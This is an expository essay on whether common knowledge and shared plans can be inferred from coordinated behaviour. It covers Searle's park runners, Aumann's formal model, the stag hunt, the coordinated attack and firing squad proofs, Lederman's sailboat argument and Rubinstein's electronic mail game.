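# Inferring common knowledge and shared plans from observed behaviour

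## What would have to be inferred, and from what

Inferring common knowledge and shared plans from behaviour is a problem in philosophy, economics, psychology and law. An observer sees several people act in parallel and wants to know whether they share a plan and whether each of them knows that the others know what is going on. Competition authorities face this problem when rival firms raise their prices in the same week, and psychologists face it when two small children carry out a task side by side.

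The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known example in 1990, and *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (Ludwig 2007) quotes the passage at length. People are scattered over the grass in a park. Rain begins, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. Searle then imagines that the runners are instead dancers in an outdoor ballet, whose choreography brings them to the same shelter with exactly the same movements.

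Film of both scenes records who ran, when and by what path, but not why. Rain is a clue, but a performance may go ahead in a shower, and other explanations are possible. The picnickers might have agreed over lunch to meet at the shelter if the weather turned, or a few might be running only because the others are. The small adjustments runners make to each other's movements are weak evidence of a shared plan because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* points out, people fleeing a storm also tend to avoid colliding.

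Searle concluded that the difference must be internal and lie in what the runners intend. Some philosophers think he concluded this too quickly, because they understand intention through the action itself and not as a separate state of mind behind it. On either view, a few seconds of film are not enough to establish what the runners intend.

### Knowing, and knowing that others know

When everyone in a group knows a fact, philosophers now call it mutual knowledge, even if no one knows that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which each student has heard that the instructor will be late but may think she is the only one who has. The students lack the right higher-order beliefs, that is, beliefs about someone's beliefs. Ann has a second-order belief if she believes that Bob believes the instructor will be late, and a third-order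 belief if she believes that Bob believes that she believes it.

A group has *common knowledge* of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The upper levels can look like a logician's ornament. Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, devised a set of stories to show that they are not, each story securing one more level while the next one fails. A cinema called the Roxy is running a different Marx Brothers film every night. Ann and Bob read the early edition of Wednesday's newspaper together, and it lists *A Day at the Races*. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. After that the stories diverge:

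- Ann sees the correction and Bob does not. She knows which film is on; he is mistaken.
- Bob sees the correction and circles it in red, and Ann later finds the circle. Both know the film, and Ann knows that Bob knows. Bob has no way of knowing that she has seen the late edition.
- Ann marks the correction in blue and then watches, unobserved, as Bob comes across her mark. She now knows that he knows that she knows. But Bob, unaware that she was watching, supposes that she still thinks him misinformed.
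- Bob circles the correction, Ann finds the circle, and Bob happens to see her find it. In a mirror Ann sees him watching. She knows that he knows that she knows that he knows. He has missed her glance in the mirror, so the next level fails.

The recipe can be continued forever, but if the two of them had read the late edition together, they would have reached all the levels at once. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, noted that when two people are present at an event and see each other there, it becomes common knowledge between them. An event that people witness together, while seeing that the others witness it too, is a *public event*.

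In every version, Ann next asks Bob in the same words whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy that night, so an observer cannot tell from her words which version is true. Clark and Marshall argue that a careful speaker would not phrase the question that way in any of the versions above, because Bob might think of the wrong film. A listener who trusted Ann to be careful could therefore conclude a good deal from her question. But the listener would have to assume that she is careful, because the question alone is not evidence of that.

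Aumann also formalised the idea in a way that allows proofs. He lists the possible states of the world and, for each person, groups together the states that person cannot tell apart. A person knows a fact if it holds in every state in the group that contains the true state. His example has four states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and *a* is the true one. Person 1 cannot tell *a* from *b*, or *c* from *d*. Person 2 cannot tell *a*, *b* and *c* apart but would recognise *d*. Both people know that the state is not *d*. But as far as person 2 can tell, the state could be *c*, and in *c* person 1 could not rule out *d*. So person 2 does not know that person 1 knows the state is not *d*.

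On this definition, a group has common knowledge of a fact only if the fact holds in every state that a chain of such confusions can reach from the true state, however many times the chain passes from one person to the other. Here the chain runs from *a* to *c* to *d*, where the fact is false. Because a single chain to a state where the fact is false is enough to refute common knowledge, establishing it requires ruling out every such chain.

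*Common belief* has the same structure as common knowledge, but with belief in place of knowledge at every level, so it can be false. Ann and Bob had a false common belief on Wednesday morning, when they read the early edition. Each wrongly believed that *A Day at the Races* was on, each believed that the other believed it, and so on. If they had arranged to meet at the Roxy, they would have turned up just as punctually as if the listing had been right. People act on what they believe, so an observer cannot tell common knowledge from false common belief by their behaviour alone, and has to check the facts as well before attributing knowledge to them.

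Several writers developed the idea within a decade. Morris Friedell analysed it mathematically in a 1967 technical report, which became *On the structure of shared awareness* (Friedell 1969), and used the phrase "common opinion". Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in *Convention* (1969), as part of an account of how language can rest on conventions that nobody agreed to. Stephen Schiffer needed the same structure in 1972 to define what a speaker means. He called it "mutual knowledge", a term that now means only that everyone knows something, whether or not they know that others know it. Aumann's paper followed in 1976. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis later called his own term, "common knowledge", unfortunate because nothing guarantees that what people hold in this way is knowledge, or even true.

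In everyday English, "common knowledge" has a different meaning. Saying it is common knowledge that Dallas is in Texas seems to mean roughly that a typical member of the community knows it. Lederman (2017) observes in *Uncommon Knowledge* that a fact can meet this standard even if some people have never heard of it, in which case it fails to meet even the lowest level of the technical definition, that everyone knows it.

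A closer idea is that of something being out in the open between people. *Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) illustrates it with two examples from the philosopher Jane Heal. In the first, two people are dining together when a loud quarrel starts at the next table, and one catches the other's eye and grimaces. The quarrel is then out in the open between them. On another evening, one of them drops a piece of potato and tries to retrieve it discreetly, hoping the other hasn't noticed. The other has noticed but tactfully pretends not to, so both know about the potato without its being out in the open.

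Philosophers disagree about whether a matter that is in the open is thereby common knowledge in the technical sense. Lederman answers the old objection that finite minds have no room for infinitely many beliefs by pointing out that someone who thinks nobody has ever seen Santa Claus believes, for every positive number, that nobody has seen him exactly that many times. His own doubt is that each person is slightly uncertain about how things appear to the other, and this uncertainty grows with every level of knowledge about the other's knowledge. Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, accepts the everyday phenomenon but explains it without infinitely many levels. She argues that people know something in common when they unite in a single state of knowing it, with the help of signals such as eye contact. If either of them is right, an observer may have excellent evidence that a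 matter was in the open and still have none that the people involved had infinitely many levels of knowledge about it.

### Why a plan is a separate thing to infer

The people running from the rain can see one another getting wet. If any group has common knowledge that it is raining, they do, but they have no shared plan.

People can know one another's intentions and still have no shared plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* considers two people who each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow. This may be common knowledge between them, and they may even say "we intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow", without intending to go together. Searle gives the example of business-school graduates who have all absorbed Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each intends to do his part to help humanity by pursuing his own interests. They share this aim, and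 they can have any matching beliefs about one another that a theorist cares to add, but they are still not acting together.

Close physical cooperation can mislead in the same way. In another of Searle's examples, which Ludwig discusses, Jones stirs while Smith pours, and a hollandaise sauce results. They may be making it together, or Jones may have noticed that Smith was pouring and seized the chance to stir, and Smith may be paying no attention to Jones.

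A shared plan, which philosophers also call a shared intention, consists of several people's intentions that fit together and aim at doing something jointly. Philosophers disagree about what makes them fit. Michael Bratman argues that a shared plan consists of individual intentions whose detailed sub-plans mesh, while Margaret Gilbert argues that it requires a joint commitment that no party can cancel alone.

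The opposite case, a plan without common knowledge, is harder to judge. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals arrange a joint attack through messengers who may be captured. They seem to have a plan, although whoever sent the last message cannot know that it arrived. Some philosophers would say that the generals do not quite share a plan, because they include common knowledge in their characterisation of shared intention, as Lederman says Bratman and others do. On this view, evidence against common knowledge is also evidence against a shared plan. For philosophers who leave it out, whether the generals have common knowledge and whether they share a plan are separate questions.

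### The stag hunt

Both questions arise in a simple form in a *coordination game*, where each person does best by matching or complementing what the others do. Lewis opens his book with eleven examples. In one, two people want to meet and hardly care where. In another, a telephone call is cut off, and one caller must ring back while the other waits. In a third, contented oligopolists, the few large sellers in a market, each set a price within the range they expect from the rest. In all eleven, people base their choices on what they expect others to choose. Lewis looks for equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which nobody could have done better by changing only their own choice.

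One of the eleven comes from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any of them leaves to chase a hare, the stag escapes. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, calls it "a story that became a game" and notes that Rousseau doesn't say what a hare or a share of the deer is worth. Suppose there are two hunters. Catching the stag together is worth 10 to each, a hare is worth 4, and waiting for the stag alone brings nothing. The first number in each cell is the first hunter's payoff.

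| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunter: stag** | 10, 10 | 0, 4 |
| **First hunter: hare** | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

If neither hunter randomises, the game has two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. A hunter who goes after hares gets 4 whatever his partner does. A hunter who stays on the stag gets, on average, 10 times the probability that his partner also stays, so the stag is the better choice when that probability exceeds 0.4. The partner faces the same choice, and his decision depends on how likely he thinks the first hunter is to stay. To predict what the other will do, each hunter therefore needs beliefs about the other's beliefs.

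If an observer sees both hunters waiting for the stag, the observer can infer that each gave the other at least a 0.4 chance of staying, provided the assumed payoffs are correct and the hunters care about nothing else. The observer still doesn't know why they were that confident. They may have made an agreement the night before, or each may have guessed that people in the area hunt stags. Two hunters chasing hares are no easier to interpret, because they may also have planned it.

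### The evidence, and four views of it

Single actions like these are the weakest evidence. Repeated actions are better, because twenty successful stag hunts in a row are unlikely to be luck, though habit would explain them as well as a plan would. Reactions to disturbance are often better evidence than further repetition. If the rain stops halfway, picnickers have no reason to keep running, while dancers continue to their marks. If a dancer falls, the others may rearrange themselves to cover the gap.

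A message can state a plan outright, but the sender may be lying and the recipient may not have read it. An observer can also ask people what they believe, perhaps paying them for accurate answers, which economists call belief elicitation. This method is limited for deeply nested beliefs. Lederman cites experiments in which people did little better than chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes. Records of reasoning, such as diaries, meeting minutes and the working notes that some AI systems write before they act, come closest to giving the reasons for an action, provided that the recorded reasons are the ones that led to the action.

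Researchers disagree about how much an observer can infer from such evidence. One view is that reliable coordination proves a group has common knowledge, because anything less would leave somebody with a reason to hold back. Another is that coordination does not show this, since people can coordinate by habit or by thinking only a step or two ahead. For shared plans, some researchers treat the plan as a hypothesis and infer it when it explains the behaviour better than separate aims would. Others look beyond the joint result to how the partners treat each other, such as whether one waits when the other falls behind and whether anyone objects when a partner walks off.

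## The view that reliable coordination proves common knowledge

The best case for this view comes from the theory of distributed computing, which deals with computers that work together by exchanging messages. The case starts from the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formulated in 1978. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes it as the first problem in the field to be proved unsolvable.

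In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) describe two divisions of an army camped on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. The divisions will win if they attack at the same time, but either will lose if it attacks alone. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who normally needs an hour to cross but may get lost in the dark or be captured. On this night, he gets through every time. Halpern and Moses ask how long the generals need to arrange the attack.

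The two generals never manage to coordinate their attack by exchanging messages. Suppose General A sends the order "Let's attack at dawn" and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, and General B would not attack without it, so A can't count on B. B therefore sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B doesn't know that it arrived, and realises that A won't attack without it. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge about the other general's knowledge, but whoever sent the last message still doesn't know whether it arrived.

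The proof that no number of deliveries is enough is by induction. Assume that the generals follow fixed rules under which they attack together or not at all, and neither attacks if no message gets through. Zero deliveries are then too few. Now suppose that *k* deliveries are too few but *k* + 1 are enough. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it had been lost. The other general attacks whenever he does, so both would attack without the last message. But then *k* deliveries would be enough, which contradicts the assumption. Generals who follow such rules therefore never attack, however many messages are delivered.

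After a thousand safe deliveries, the generals would have a thousand levels of knowledge, but they would still have to stay in camp. Halpern and Moses proved that under any rules that guarantee a joint attack, whenever the generals attack, they have common knowledge that they are attacking. Halpern and Moses also proved that an unreliable messenger cannot produce common knowledge. Anything that is common knowledge after his deliveries would have been common knowledge at the same time if he had delivered nothing.

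### From acting to knowing

These theorems rest on an exact definition of knowledge, which *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) states in a general form. A *run* is one possible complete history, moment by moment. A *system* is the set of all runs that the agents' rules and circumstances allow. An agent's *local state* is the information its choice of action can depend on, such as its memory, the messages it has received and the time on its clock. An agent knows a fact at a given moment if the fact holds at every moment, in any run of the system, when the agent has that same local state. This is Aumann's definition with moments in runs in place of states of the world.

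Suppose the generals' rules allow one order from A and one reply from B. If A sends the order, there are three possible runs:

| Run | A's order | B's reply | What A has received by dawn | What B has received by dawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arrives | arrives | the reply | the order |
| 2 | arrives | goes astray | nothing | the order |
| 3 | goes astray | none | nothing | nothing |

In run 1 every message arrives, and both generals know that B has the order. But B cannot tell run 1 from run 2, and in run 2 A cannot tell whether it is run 3, where B has heard nothing. So it is not common knowledge in run 1 that B has the order. The same reasoning rules out an attack. If B attacks in run 1, he also attacks in run 2, where he has the same information. A must then attack in run 2, and therefore in run 3. So B would have to attack in run 3 as well, where no message has reached either camp.

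Moses derives such results from what he calls the knowledge of preconditions principle: if a fact is a necessary condition for an agent's action, so is the agent's knowledge of that fact. His example is a cash machine that pays out only to customers with good credit. When the machine loses its connection to the bank, it turns away a customer who has plenty of money. The bank's rule concerns only the state of the account, but the machine has to refuse because it can't be sure of obeying the rule without knowing that state.

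The proof takes five steps:

1. Assume that in no run of the system does the machine pay a customer whose credit is bad.
2. Suppose that at some moment it nevertheless pays without knowing that the customer's credit is good.
3. By the definition of knowledge, there is then a possible moment at which the machine has the same local state and the customer's credit is bad.
4. The machine's local state settles whether it pays, so it pays at that moment too.
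5. This contradicts the first step, so the machine never pays without knowing that the credit is good.

The proof could fail at the fourth step, which assumes that an agent always does the same thing in the same local state. Someone who acts on a coin toss that the model leaves out of that state violates this assumption. Moses calls an action that satisfies it a "conscious action", although the term has nothing to do with consciousness.

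The extension to groups concerns strictly simultaneous actions, meaning that in every run, whenever one member of the group acts, all the others act at the same moment. Moses illustrates it with the firing squad problem, in which all the agents must fire together, and only after at least one of them has received a "go" message. Suppose Carol and Dan are two of the agents. Dan can fire only if a "go" message has arrived, so by the principle he knows that one has arrived whenever he fires. Carol never fires unless Dan does, so anything necessary for Dan to fire is also necessary for Carol to fire. Dan's knowing about the message is therefore necessary for Carol to fire, and by the principle she knows that he knows when she fires. Her knowing this is in turn necessary for Dan to fire, so he knows that she knows that he knows. The same reasoning can be repeated without limit, so when the agents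 fire, it is common knowledge among them that a "go" message has arrived.

*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives an example in which a shared clock makes common knowledge possible. Suppose every message from Alice to Bob arrives either at once or exactly one minute later, and both of them know the rules and read the same clock. At 12:00 Alice sends a message that includes the time of sending. She cannot tell at that point whether Bob has it yet. At 12:01 he has it in every run in which she sent it, and both of them can see that it is 12:01. Bob knows whether the message took a minute and Alice doesn't, but in either case, no chain of runs, each of which Alice or Bob can't tell apart from the one before, leads to a run in which she sent nothing. So at 12:01 it is common knowledge that she sent the message, and if their rules require them to act on it at 12:01,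 they will act together.

### What an observer can infer

These results let an observer infer common knowledge without interviewing anyone or intercepting messages. If she knows that a group's rules guarantee simultaneous action, then as soon as she sees the group act, she can conclude that its members have common knowledge of every necessary condition for acting.

But the guarantee covers every possible run, and the observer has seen only a few. Less cautious generals might follow a rule in which General A sends an order each night and attacks at dawn regardless, while General B attacks only if the order reaches him. If the messenger gets through on 95% of nights, there is about a 36% chance that twenty attacks in a row will be joint. Someone watching those twenty dawns would see perfect coordination, although General A never knew that B was coming. Halpern and Moses themselves point out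 that it is easy to write rules that make a joint attack highly probable, given suitable odds of delivery.

An observer who has established that a group coordinates reliably can attribute strong beliefs to its members, but inferring common knowledge requires certainty. In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, Zamir and Moses (2020) proved that an agent's average degree of belief in a condition when it acts equals the probability that the condition holds when it acts. Belief here means the probability that fits the agent's information, whatever the agent feels. In the example, General A's belief that B will attack is 95%. Zamir and Moses also showed that if a condition must hold in 99% of the cases in which an agent acts, then with a probability of at least 90% the agent will be at least 90% confident of it when acting.

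A longer recording would not remove the difficulty, because different rules can produce the same events. In an example from Moses, Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and he receives it at time 2. Alice knows at time 2 that Bob has it if messages always take exactly one unit of time, but not if messages sometimes go missing. A complete record would be identical in both cases, since they differ only in what else could have happened.

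The members of the group have to know the rules as well. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) gives an example in which it is common knowledge that two agents start with the values 0 and 1. One of them then outputs either the smaller value or the larger. Her choice is common knowledge only if it is also common knowledge how she chooses. In Halpern and Moses's framework this condition always holds, because any fact that is true throughout every run is automatically common knowledge, including the fact that the agents follow their rules. An observer who applies the theorem is therefore already assuming that the agents' rules are common knowledge.

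The observer's inference is well supported when somebody designed the system and she can read its rules. An engineer can inspect a bank's software and establish what has to be true before two branches update an account. Some designs make common knowledge easy to achieve. Halpern and Moses note that when processors base their knowledge on one common memory, as AI agents that share a data store might, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge among them all. Strangers running across a park have no program to read, so the observer has to guess their rules from the behaviour she is trying to explain.

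### Knowledge without anyone thinking it

Even where the theorem applies, it establishes knowledge only in a thin sense. Moses asks what it could mean for a computer in a network to know something when "we may be talking about a 10-line program". He answers that the designer ascribes the knowledge from outside, by working out what follows from the information in the program's local state. The program need not calculate what it knows or represent it anywhere. By the same definition, when a bedside lamp's switch is off, the switch knows that the lamp is not lit. Whether it knows that the lamp is lit when it is on depends on whether the bulb can burn out.

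A person who knows something in the psychological sense can usually bring it to mind, draw further conclusions from it and be surprised if it turns out to be wrong. Ascribed knowledge guarantees none of this. Soldiers who have learned to step off at a drumbeat may have common knowledge of the drumbeat, in Moses's sense, while each of them is thinking about something else. *A declarative approach to specifying Paxos using three-valued modal fixpoint logic* (2025), a paper about a method by which computers agree on a value, makes a similar point about ants, which move a leaf without knowing that they belong to a colony and without the colony conferring before each step.

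The thin sense has the advantage of not requiring anyone to hold infinitely many thoughts. Fagin and colleagues report that when each agent has only finitely many possible local states, common knowledge amounts to some finite number of levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows". The generals' problem remains in such systems, so the infinity in the definition does not cause it.

Even things without intentions can have common knowledge in the ascribed sense. If two lawn sprinklers run on one timer and neither can ever start without the other, then in this sense they have common knowledge that the timer has switched on.

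### Acting at different times

Many joint actions are not simultaneous, so the theorem does not apply to them. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) uses another story about generals to argue that people can act jointly without common belief about what each will do. Philosophers and computer scientists had long held that joint action requires such belief.

General Y is on a hill above an enemy camp, and her forces are too weak to win alone. General Z, who knows nothing about the enemy, will reach the hill at noon the next day, but Y has to move on before then. Following her training, she sets traps on the enemy's line of retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning she receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z, and she concludes that there will be no battle. At noon Z arrives, hears about the traps and attacks.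 The enemy flees into the traps and loses.

The two generals defeated the enemy jointly, but they never had a common belief that they were doing so. Until noon, Z did not think there was an enemy there, and from 11:30, Y thought that Z would never arrive. However, each had the right beliefs when they acted. When Y laid the traps, she believed that Z would attack and that, when he did, he would believe she had laid them. When Z attacked, he believed that Y had laid the traps with that expectation.

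Friedenberg and Halpern call this *action-stamped common belief*. A group has it about a fact if each member, whenever acting for the group, believes the fact, believes that the others believe it whenever they act for the group, and so on without end. The definition allows one person to act several times, as Y does in a second version of the story, where she sets traps first to the south of a town and then to the west. The definition makes no difference when the actions are simultaneous, and ordinary common belief is still necessary in that case.

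They proved that two conditions are equivalent. The first is that, throughout the system, nobody acts for the group without believing that all its members do their parts when they are supposed to. The second is that the group always has action-stamped common belief that all its members do so. The first implies the second because, if everyone who acts has the belief in every run anyone considers possible, then everyone who acts also believes that the others have it when they act, and so on at every further level.

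The first condition is a problem for an observer because it is already a claim about beliefs. Friedenberg and Halpern defend it as part of what joint behaviour means, using the example of two bank robbers. Jasper and Horace independently decide to rob the same bank on the same day. Each has found out about only half of the security systems, and by luck they are different halves. Between them they disable the alarms, both escape with a small fortune, and neither ever learns about the other. A well-planned robbery by two partners could look the same on camera.

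Their condition does change which evidence counts. If General Y wrote in her diary at 11:30 that all was lost, the entry would show that she and Z had no common belief at noon. It would not show that they had failed to act jointly, because the beliefs that matter are the ones she held while laying the traps. Friedenberg and Halpern apply this to rescue robots. Suppose that rescuers shore up a collapsed building so that a robot can lift off the roof, and the robot arrives after eight hours instead of the expected two or three. A robot that required common belief would not start, since the people inside might have given up on it by then, but one that considered only what they believed while doing their part could go ahead.

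### When timing is imprecise

Requiring strict simultaneity creates a problem even for actions that seem to happen at the same time. Suppose Alice and Bob no longer share a clock, and Alice sends Bob a message that does not mention the time. It still arrives either at once or one minute later. After one minute, Alice knows that Bob has it. But Bob cannot tell whether she sent it just now or a minute ago, so he has to wait a minute after receiving it before he can be sure that she knows he has it. Since the message may have taken a minute to arrive, Alice has to wait two minutes after sending it before she can be sure that Bob is sure. Every further round takes another minute, so they never reach common knowledge. The argument also holds if the possible delay is only a nanosecond.

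Halpern and Moses concluded that no new fact becomes common knowledge in a practical computer network, where clocks and delivery times are always somewhat uncertain. Strictly speaking, the same is true of people, who need slightly different and uncertain amounts of time to take in what they hear. This undermines the view, because if nothing in the real world is guaranteed to be exactly simultaneous, an observer will never meet a case to which the theorem fully applies.

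One reply is to measure time more coarsely. Fagin and colleagues argue that a model which treats an announcement as reaching everyone at once is good enough if the finer model meets the same requirements. If people only have to leave a building within the same minute, differences of a few milliseconds don't matter. Another reply is to weaken the knowledge along with the coordination. When rules guarantee that people act within, say, a second of each other, the theorem has a counterpart in which everyone comes to know the relevant fact within a second of each other, to know within a second of each other that this is so, and so on. If a messenger is certain to arrive within a given time, the generals can easily coordinate this way. General A sends the order and attacks immediately, and B attacks on receiving it. If the messenger may never arrive, the rules could instead guarantee only that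 if one general attacks, the other eventually will. Halpern and Moses proved that under any such rules, neither general ever attacks.

In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) changed the definition of common knowledge. In their example, two generals want to attack a city at sundown if conditions are favourable, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary to the other. The emissary is certain to arrive, in one to two hours, but neither general has an accurate clock. By the traditional definition, the conditions are not common knowledge before sundown, and by then it is too late to prepare. Yet the first general should clearly start preparing when she sends the emissary, and the second when the emissary arrives.

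Their definition ties each person's knowledge to an event that person experiences. The conditions are common knowledge between the first general *as she sends* the emissary and the second *as she receives* him if the first knows, when she sends him, that the second will know, when she receives him, that the first knew when she sent him, and so on. The two events may be hours apart, but they must co-occur, meaning that in every possible history either both happen or neither does. Gonczarowski and Moses proved that co-occurrence is necessary and sufficient for a message to create common knowledge of its content in this sense.

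This restores much of the original case. They analysed a family of games in which two players must each decide when to attack. The games differ in who learns what and how long messages take. If a failed attack brings an infinite loss, the players have an equilibrium with a positive expected payoff exactly when they can attain the new kind of common knowledge that an attack would succeed and that each will learn this in time. If the loss is finite, the condition is a probabilistic version of this common knowledge.

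The new definition still requires certainty. If the emissary might fail to arrive, the two events no longer co-occur and there is no common knowledge. The same is true in the electronic mail game, where messages sometimes get lost, although action-stamped common belief can survive there. An observer who sees both armies outside the city at sundown therefore still has to find out whether the emissary could have failed to arrive.

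## The view that coordination shows no common knowledge

Halpern and Moses's theorem about simultaneous action applies to groups whose rules guarantee success. In ordinary life, people usually act without a guarantee, once success seems likely enough. Sceptics about common knowledge argue that an observer who sees them succeed can infer little more than that they thought success was likely enough.

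### What one choice reveals

In the stag hunt described earlier, a hunter who stays at his post shows only that he gave his partner at least a 0.4 chance of staying. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a hare were worth 9 to him instead of 4, staying would show that he put the chance at 0.9 or more. An observer who could secretly change what he gets for a hare could measure his confidence by finding the value at which he leaves his post. The change would have to be secret because a partner who heard of it might expect him to leave, and he would have to take that into account when deciding.

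Even then the observer would not know where the hunter's confidence comes from. The hunter may have seen his partner wait by the same tree every autumn, or may think him too stubborn ever to leave. He doesn't need any belief about what his partner expects of him in either case. He needs one only if he assumes that his partner also weighs the payoffs, and so will stay only if he gives the hunter a probability above 0.4 of staying. But the observer gets this second level of belief from an assumption about how the hunter sees his partner, because the hunter's choice to stay would be the same without it.

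Lewis saw that people can coordinate through mistakes about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his point with a couple, Liz and Robert, who have lost each other in a department store with four floors. Each goes to the second floor because each believes that the other will go there like an automaton. Both are wrong, but they still find each other. They could also meet if each rightly believed that the other was choosing deliberately, but wrongly believed that the other took them for an automaton. Lewis did not count such cases as conventions, although a camera in the store would record the same reunion in all of them.

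### The sailboat

Lederman goes further and doubts that people have common knowledge even of what is in plain view. He imagines a game show with two contestants, Roman and Columba, who are ideal reasoners. They can see the stage and each other's faces, and each has a button. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast and then replace it with another boat, chosen at random. If the new mast is taller and both contestants press, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses when the new mast is not taller, or who presses alone, pays $100. In the round Lederman describes, the new mast is 300 cm tall.

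The difference is obvious to both of them, and on the theory that Lederman attacks, ideal reasoners have common knowledge of whatever is out in the open between them. Before the game, the hosts publicly explain two facts about eyesight, so on this theory the players have common knowledge of these facts as well:

- If the mast looks a certain height to a player, then for all that player knows, it is that height.
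- If the mast looks a certain height to one player, then for all that player knows, it looks 3% shorter to the other.

"For all Roman knows" means that Roman cannot rule it out. Lederman gets the 3% by assuming that people correctly pick the taller of two objects only 80% of the time when their heights differ by that much, which is roughly in line with laboratory measurements. Someone who is right only 80% of the time does not know which object is taller, just as nobody knows that a coin with an 80% chance of heads will land heads.

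The argument then runs as follows:

1. The mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman.
2. For all Roman knows, it looks 291 cm tall to Columba.
3. Roman knows that if it does, then for all Columba knows, it looks 282.3 cm tall to him. So for all Roman knows, for all Columba knows, it looks 282.3 cm tall to Roman.
4. Each further round adds another "for all he knows" or "for all she knows" and takes off another 3%.
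5. After 37 rounds the height is 97.2 cm, which is less than the test.
6. If the mast looked 97.2 cm tall to one of them, then for all that player knew, it would be 97.2 cm tall. So at the 38th level, they cannot rule out that the mast is shorter than the test.

Both players know that the mast is taller than a metre, and Roman knows that Columba knows this. Their knowledge of each other's knowledge fails only after many levels, but common knowledge requires every level. Better eyesight would not give them common knowledge, because an uncertainty of 1% would still bring the height below 100 cm after 110 rounds of the argument, and one of 0.1% after 1,099. The argument works even if both players know their own minds perfectly, since each round relies only on what one of them doesn't know about the other.

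Lederman extends the argument to things that have no height to measure. If width, curvature and colour change slightly in each round, the sailboat becomes a sheet of canvas on a pole. If pitch and volume change, a spoken announcement becomes an animal noise. Roman himself can become a little greyer and squatter in each round until, for all the two of them commonly know, he looks like a rock to Columba. Rocks know nothing, so the players have no common knowledge of anything. Lederman admits that real people have seldom heard such facts about perception announced publicly, and that he has therefore not proved that people never have common knowledge. But he thinks the argument makes this hypothesis worth taking seriously.

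Roman should clearly press the button all the same. As long as he is sure about the mast, pressing is the better choice if he gives Columba more than a 1 in 11 chance of pressing. Lederman thinks Roman knows from experience that she will. People pass the soup at dinner without dropping it, walk down busy streets without colliding, and can usually work an unfamiliar kind of doorknob. Roman may have learned that when two people have both looked at something, and checked that the other was looking, they tend to do what is plainly best for both. He can apply this without wondering what Columba thinks about his thoughts. Lederman also cites experiments in which distracted people tended to coordinate when they should not have, rather than fail to coordinate when they should, as one would expect if coordinating were close to a reflex.

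Common knowledge would not determine what the players do, either. Even with common knowledge of the prizes, the mast and each other's rationality, both could leave the button alone because each expects the other to do the same.

### Objections to the sailboat argument

In 2022 the philosopher Daniel Immerman challenged the claim about how the mast looks to the other player, arguing that people often know that a thing does not look slightly different to someone else. Sometimes, as Sbardolini explains in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024), they know this because they know it could not look any other way. Lederman's argument moves from 300 cm to 97 cm in many steps, so it would fail if the players could rule out a further difference at any step. But Lederman can make each step as small as he likes, so Immerman needs cases in which people can rule out even tiny differences. Such cases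 are easier to imagine for whether something is a boat than for how tall its mast looks.

The philosopher Richmond Thomason treats Lederman's argument as a form of scepticism. As Sbardolini reports his view, common knowledge, like ordinary knowledge, depends on the circumstances and on what is at risk. People can know that they have hands without refuting every far-fetched story in which they don't. Similarly, Roman and Columba could ignore a possibility that arises only after 37 rounds of imagined misperception.

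If Immerman or Thomason is right, people can have common knowledge. But coordination still would not be evidence of it, because Roman would press the button for the same reason whether or not he had it.

### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein turned the coordinated attack problem into a game with probabilities and payoffs. Lederman (2017) works through a version of it in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*. A coin toss decides whether conditions are good or bad, and then two players, Row and Column, each choose whether to stay out or go in. A player who stays out always gets 0. A player who goes in gets 1 if conditions are good and the other player also goes in, and otherwise loses 2.

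Only Row learns what the conditions are. If they are good, his computer sends a message to Column's, which automatically replies, and the two computers go on acknowledging each other's messages until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1 in 10 chance of getting lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent, and chooses what to do.

A player who knows that conditions are good should go in only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to go in. Suppose Row's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either his message got lost (probability 0.1), or it arrived and the reply got lost (probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that his message got lost is therefore 0.1/0.19 = 10/19. The same calculation applies to either player's last message, however many they have sent. Staying out always earns 0, and the table shows the most a player could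 expect from going in.

| Messages sent | What the player must allow for | Best possible average from going in |
|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | Conditions are certainly bad | −2 |
| Column 0 | 10/11 chance that conditions are bad | −1.73 |
| Row 1 | 10/19 chance that Column has sent 0 and stays out | −0.58 |
| Column 1 | 10/19 chance that Row has sent only 1 and stays out | −0.58 |
| Row 2 | 10/19 chance that Column has sent only 1 and stays out | −0.58 |

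The same reasoning applies however many messages the players send. A player who has sent a hundred should stay out, because the other has probably sent one too few to go in and would stay out for the same reason. Rubinstein proved that if it is common knowledge that the players are rational, neither ever goes in.

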